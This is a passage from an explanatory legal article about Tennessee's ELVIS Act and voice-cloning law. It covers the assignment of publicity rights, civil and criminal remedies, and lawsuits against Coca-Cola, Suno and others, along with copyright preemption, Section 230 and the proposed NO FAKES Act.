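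A record company's right to sue also does not let it approve clones. The publication and tool clauses require the artist's permission, which a contract to distribute recordings does not necessarily include. According to Music Business Worldwide, the musician Jason Isbell and others similarly argue in a class action against Suno that a company's authority to license a recording does not by itself extend to the performer's identity. Suno had signed a licensing deal with Warner Music Group in November 2025.

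### Selling the rights to one's own voice

The statute calls publicity rights "freely assignable and licensable". A license lets someone else use the right, while an assignment transfers ownership of it. Celebrities have long assigned these rights, as Presley did to Boxcar Enterprises and Woods did to his own company. Rothman warns that assignments could leave people without control of their own identities. An unknown singer might sign over the rights to her voice in her first contract. If she later became famous, a company could release new songs in her voice without asking her.

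The 2024 amendments may protect a singer who has assigned the rights in her voice to a company. While a person is alive, the new clauses require authorization from "the individual" and do not mention anyone to whom the individual has assigned the right. On this reading, the company would own the right but would still need the singer's approval for each cloned song. Rothman thinks the statute could even be read to mean that living people cannot assign their rights at all. That reading is hard to reconcile with another section, which makes the rights exclusive to a living person "subject to the assignment or licensing of such rights". The company could also argue that the singer authorized its future songs when she signed the contract. The Act does not resolve the conflict, so a court would have to decide how much control she had given up.

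A similar problem arises after the person dies. The liability clauses require permission from the executor, administrator, heirs or devisees, but do not list a company that has bought the rights from the family. Other sections expressly give such a buyer exclusive rights, which would be worth little if the buyer could not grant permission. A court would probably treat the omission as a drafting gap.

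### Civil remedies

The ELVIS Act extended existing remedies to voices. The Tennessee Code (2010) already contained every civil remedy in the current *Tenn. Code § 47-25-1106*. The 2024 law added the word "voice" and gave record companies the right to sue.

A court can issue an injunction forbidding further unauthorized use. It can also impound disputed materials while the case continues and order their destruction after a final judgment. Under the statute, these materials include plates, molds, tapes, film negatives and "other articles by means of which such materials may be reproduced". That phrase could cover a downloadable model of one singer's voice. Destroying a music generator with many lawful uses would be much more drastic, and the court could choose some "other reasonable disposition" instead.

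*Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Presley's rights holders are seeking damages, an injunction and the destruction of unauthorized copies, including those in Suno's datasets. They are also suing for copyright infringement, so a court might grant some of these remedies without relying on Tennessee law.

A successful plaintiff can recover actual damages plus any of the defendant's profits not already counted in those damages. If a cloned song took $10,000 in sales from a singer and earned its maker $15,000, including that $10,000, she would recover $15,000 in total.

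The Act does not set statutory damages, which are fixed sums that a plaintiff can recover without proving a loss. The phrase appears once, in a provision that lets a court sell seized equipment to pay such damages, but the statute never gives an amount. This makes the law less useful to private citizens than its broad definition of voice suggests. If someone shared a fake recording of an office worker for free, the worker might have no lost income and the defendant no profit. The statute doesn't specify whether actual damages include humiliation, and in most cases it doesn't require the loser to pay the winner's lawyers. An injunction might be the most the worker could expect.

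Members of the armed forces can recover three times the damages and profits, plus reasonable attorney fees, from a defendant who knowingly violates their rights. The rule covers reservists and members of the Tennessee National Guard who are or were in active service.

### Criminal penalties

Unauthorized use is also a Class A misdemeanor, which Bailey and colleagues say can bring up to 11 months and 29 days in jail and a fine of up to $2,500. This offense predates the ELVIS Act (Tennessee Code, 2019), but it covers the conduct listed in the liability clauses, so by adding clauses in 2024, the legislature probably expanded the offense too. Someone who knowingly shares an unauthorized voice clone for free could now face prosecution as well as a lawsuit.

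It is less clear whether the supplier of a cloning tool commits a crime. Bailey and colleagues assume so. *Tenn. Code § 47-25-1105* applies the penalty to "unauthorized use as defined in subsection (a)", and a supplier could argue that providing a tool is not using a voice. Courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

The state can also seize unlawful merchandise and the equipment used with it as contraband. The 2024 law left this power unchanged. It applies when the unauthorized use involves physical goods, so it could cover CDs with a cloned voice on them but probably not a song that exists only on a streaming service.

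## The first lawsuits and the limits set by federal law, 2025 to 2026

The first major lawsuit under the ELVIS Act involved a human singer, not AI. On November 25, 2025, the trust that controls Johnny Cash's publicity rights sued Coca-Cola in federal court in Nashville over a television commercial. The voice belonged to Shawn Barker, a professional Cash tribute performer, according to *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit* (Callahan, 2026).

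### The Cash trust's suit against Coca-Cola

The commercial, "Go the Distance", began airing in August 2025 and showed fans drinking Coca-Cola at college football games. Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer* describes the trust's main allegation, that an advertising agency hired a tribute singer to sound as much like Cash as possible. Cash died in 2003, but his estate still licenses his voice, including for Super Bowl commercials. The trust said Coca-Cola had made endorsement deals with other singers and knew it needed permission, but never asked for a license.

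If true, these allegations fit the advertising clause closely. The harder factual question was whether the voice was readily identifiable as Cash's. Barker had posted about the commercial with the hashtag #johnnycash, and Cash fans replied that they had at first thought the song was one of his they had never heard. Complete Music Update reports that the trust used these replies as evidence.

The replies are useful because nobody was asking the fans to identify a voice for a lawsuit. But people who read a Cash tribute singer's posts probably know Cash's voice unusually well, and viewers who noticed no resemblance had little reason to comment. A survey of ordinary football viewers would have been stronger evidence. The trust did not have to prove under the Act that anyone was fooled, since a listener can recognize an imitation of Cash and know it isn't him. Confusion mattered more to its claim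 under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which also covers false endorsements. The trust also sued under Tennessee's consumer protection law.

Coca-Cola filed its answer on May 8, 2026. It admitted that the commercial contained "a male singing voice" and had appeared on ten television networks, but denied that it infringed Cash's rights. It also admitted that the voice was not Cash's. That would not have defeated the claim, because the Act covers simulations. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Coca-Cola denies Johnny Cash ‘sound-alike’ claim, disputes infringement in estate lawsuit*, the company also argued that the trust lacked standing (the legal right to bring the claim), that the First Amendment protected the commercial, that federal law preempted the state claims, and that the trust had failed to limit its own losses.

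To answer the standing defense, the trust would have had to show how it acquired Cash's rights and that they still existed. The first ten years after his death ended in 2013, but his recordings and the estate's licenses would have made it hard to prove that the rights had since gone two years without commercial use. The First Amendment defense looked weak because courts protect product advertisements less than songs or films. Preemption was a more serious issue because federal copyright law allows some imitation of recordings.

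No court ruled on the merits of these arguments. In early December 2026 the two sides agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, which bars the trust from bringing the same claim again. This was a settlement, although the headline of Callahan's article calls it a "verdict". Its terms were not public, including whether Coca-Cola paid anything. Callahan dates the filing to "Thursday (December 4)", but December 4 was a Friday, so the filing date was either December 3 or December 4. Another singer's estate can still make the same arguments against another advertiser.

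### Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Suno

Elvis Presley Enterprises sued Suno on November 6, 2026, in federal court in Northern California. Suno's software produces complete songs, including vocals, from a short written description. The plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples. According to So, they called the voice in them "readily identifiable" as Presley's, using the Act's wording. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Costa, 2026) quotes the plaintiffs on the "warm velvety resonance" of Presley's voice. They also describe how his technique shifted within a single song.

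The plaintiffs, including a second group that joined the case and controls the rights to hundreds of songs, also allege that Suno infringed the copyrights in 859 works. They want a full record of Suno's training data. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* reports that this suit and a parallel one by Eminem's publisher demand hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages. Those damages would have to come from the copyright claims, because the ELVIS Act sets no statutory damages.

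The plaintiffs also rely on Tennessee's common-law right of publicity, so the California court may have to consider whether that right still exists alongside the statute. Tennessee's state courts and the federal courts have answered that question differently.

Suno replied that its product exists to help people make original music, not to trade on anyone's name or likeness. It told the ABA Journal that it does not allow prompts for specific artists and that outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics. The plaintiffs say these safeguards do not work. According to Costa, they allege that as recently as October 2026 Suno produced a vocal that sounded like Elvis from lyrics that contained his name.

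Costa also reports that the suit relies on the Act's clause extending liability to companies that supply tools. This clause is the hardest to apply to Suno, because examples of imitation do not meet its primary-purpose test. The plaintiffs could argue that the clause also covers a product whose main function is to imitate many identifiable singers, one at a time. They would then need evidence that customers mostly use Suno this way, so records of customers' requests would help them more than records of Suno's training data.

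Suno's name filters support its position on the question of purpose, since a company that wanted to sell imitations of Presley would have little reason to block his name. But the filters may hurt Suno on the question of knowledge, because a company that blocks artists' names probably understands that most of those artists have not authorized imitations.

The publication clause fits better, but it may be hard to decide who made a song public. If Suno sends a song only to the customer who requested it, and the customer posts it elsewhere, Suno can argue that the customer published it. That argument is weaker for songs that anyone can play on Suno's website. Even then, Suno could say it did not know about a particular recording until the plaintiffs complained. The publication clause therefore seems more likely to make Suno liable for particular songs than for offering the generator.

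### The Isbell class action and related cases

The musician Jason Isbell, who lives in Tennessee, had already sued Suno on August 31, 2026, in Massachusetts, where the company is based. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Isbell and three other musicians make claims under the laws of more than a dozen states and territories. For Tennessee, they plead the statute under its old name, the Personal Rights Protection Act, and add a common-law claim.

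The musicians describe the Tennessee statute as a ban on using someone's identity for commercial or advertising purposes, which matches the advertising clause. They argue that Suno uses their identities to sell a service whenever it makes a song for a paying subscriber, and to attract subscribers whenever it makes a free one. They mention the tool clause only when discussing whether a court could treat the musicians as a single class, since that clause would require proof of primary purpose and knowledge.

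Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of songs that Suno produced from prompts containing only a musician's name. The prompt "Buddy Guy" produced the song "Stone Blues in My Shoes", whose vocals, they say, evoke the blues singer's tone and phrasing. The prompt "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song with a male vocalist. If listeners would readily identify the first voice as Buddy Guy's, it meets the Act's definition of a voice. The description of the second song shows only that Suno associates Forsyth's name with a style of music, which the Act does not protect.

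The advertising clause also protects names, so the musicians could have a claim even if the voices sound nothing like theirs. They would have to persuade the court that accepting a name as a prompt counts as using it to sell something. Their allegation that Suno's paid marketing partners promote the software by evoking particular musicians fits the clause more easily.

Klein (2026) reports in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the use of an artist's name to describe a style. The judge refused. Houghton (2026) reports in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* that the Chicks and 15 others have since joined the suit. The judge's refusal lets the case continue but does not establish that Suno broke the law.

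An earlier New York case involved a product closer to the one the tool clause describes. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, alleged that the voice-over software company Lovo had created and sold clones of their voices. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), a federal judge let their publicity claims proceed in July 2025 but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Isbell and his co-plaintiffs cite the case to argue that using someone's voice in online tutorials and investor presentations can count as advertising.

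Two other AI music cases do not test the ELVIS Act. The Presley rights holders' October 2026 suit against the AI company Anthropic concerns the use of 274 songs for training, although Callahan describes it as a test of the law. In a class action against Suno, independent artists sued under Tennessee's consumer protection law and later said they had cited that statute by mistake. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists proposed class action against Suno* reports that Judge Saylor dismissed the Tennessee claim because the artists had not answered Suno's objections to it. He did not decide whether federal copyright law preempted the claim, which was one of those objections.

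### Copyright preemption

A plaintiff who proves everything Tennessee law requires can still lose if federal law displaces the claim. The Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if it both concerns the kind of material that copyright covers, such as songs and recordings, and asserts a right equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy or distribute a work.

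A 2026 ruling from California suggests that claims about voice clones can survive this test. David Greene, a former NPR host, sued Google in state court under California law over NotebookLM, which turns users' documents into AI-narrated podcasts. He alleged that its default male host imitated his tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his claims were really about copying his recordings and that copyright law therefore preempted them.

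The federal judge disagreed and sent the case back, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Greene v. Google LLC*, a summary by the law firm that represented the Cash trust. The judge distinguished the recordings that went into Google's product from the voice it produced. Greene's claims concerned the voice, which copyright does not cover. The judge relied on Bette Midler's 1988 victory over Ford and rejected Google's argument that that ruling applied only to human imitators.

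The ruling is helpful to the Presley plaintiffs, whose case is also in a California federal court, but it does not bind their judge. It also came in a dispute over which court should hear the case. Federal judges resolve doubts in such disputes in favor of the state court, and this one did not decide whether Greene had a valid claim. In Tennessee, federal trial judges must follow the Sixth Circuit, which held in 2000 that copyright law did not preempt an actor's claim that a toy used his identity. (The actor lost for other reasons.)

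Preemption is a greater threat to claims about genuine recordings. If a singer used the publication clause to sue someone who posted one of her albums without permission, she would be objecting to the distribution of a recording, which copyright law already regulates. In 2006 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a similar claim by the singer Debra Laws, whose record company had licensed a sample of her recording for a Jennifer Lopez song. If Tennessee law allowed such claims, a singer could block uses that the copyright owner had approved.

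Defendants accused of imitation can instead rely on the Copyright Act, which states that the rights in a sound recording do not extend to a new recording that merely imitates it. Coca-Cola could have argued that Congress deliberately left people free to make sound-alike recordings and that Tennessee cannot take that freedom away. The usual reply is that Congress was limiting the rights of a recording's owner, not a singer's rights in her own identity. Midler won despite the same provision, but her case involved an advertisement. The publication clause also covers new songs that advertise nothing, where a ban on imitation interferes more directly with making music.

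### Section 230 and online platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for material that other people provide. If a user uploaded a cloned song to a video site, Section 230 would normally protect the site even if it knew about the song. But Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers state publicity laws.

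In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the appeals court that covers California decided that Section 230's exception for intellectual property law covers only federal law, so Section 230 can block a state publicity claim against a website. The appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). It allowed a television newscaster to proceed with a claim against Facebook under Pennsylvania's publicity law over the use of her photograph in online advertisements. Neither decision binds courts in Tennessee, but the argument for following *Hepp* is fairly strong there because the state's statute calls the right of publicity a property right.

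This disagreement matters most for sites that host other people's work. If a singer sued under the tool clause over a site where users share downloadable models of singers' voices, the site's operator would probably rely on Section 230, and the result could depend on where she sued.

Suno has a weaker argument, even in California. Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for material it helped create, and Suno's software generates the vocals. Suno could respond that customers choose the lyrics and describe the song, but the claim is based on the sound of Presley's voice, which a customer does not produce by typing a few words.

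### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has considered creating a federal right against voice clones. Senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in 2024 and again in April 2025, but it has not passed. The current bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill would let people control digital replicas of their voices and appearances, which it defines as highly realistic and computer-generated. The bill would not have helped the Cash trust, because Barker is a human singer. It would allow suits against services designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas, so a company that offers a general music generator could raise much the same defense as it could under Tennessee's tool clause.

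The bill would offer some remedies that Tennessee's law lacks. An office worker whose voice someone had cloned could seek $5,000 without proving a financial loss. Websites that wanted protection from liability would have to remove unauthorized replicas after a complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this would encourage sites to remove lawful speech.

The NO FAKES Act would override some state laws on digital replicas in songs, films and other expressive works, but it would preserve those enacted before January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act, enacted in 2024, would probably be preserved, because its protection against simulated voices covers the same subject even though it does not use the term "digital replica". Later amendments might not be preserved. If Tennessee expanded the publication clause in 2027, for example, a defendant could argue that federal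 law overrode the expansion.

### Proposals to override state AI laws

Broader proposals would limit state regulation of AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision, adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who also sponsors the NO FAKES Act. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to recommend legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI laws in general.

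The effect of any future override on the ELVIS Act would depend on the override's wording. The House provision exempted general laws that treat AI the same way as comparable technology. The advertising and publication clauses should fit such an exemption, because they apply equally to a tribute singer and a voice clone. The tool clause is more likely to be overridden because it regulates suppliers of technology. Tennessee could still point out that the clause does not mention AI and would apply to any other device built to reproduce a particular person's voice.
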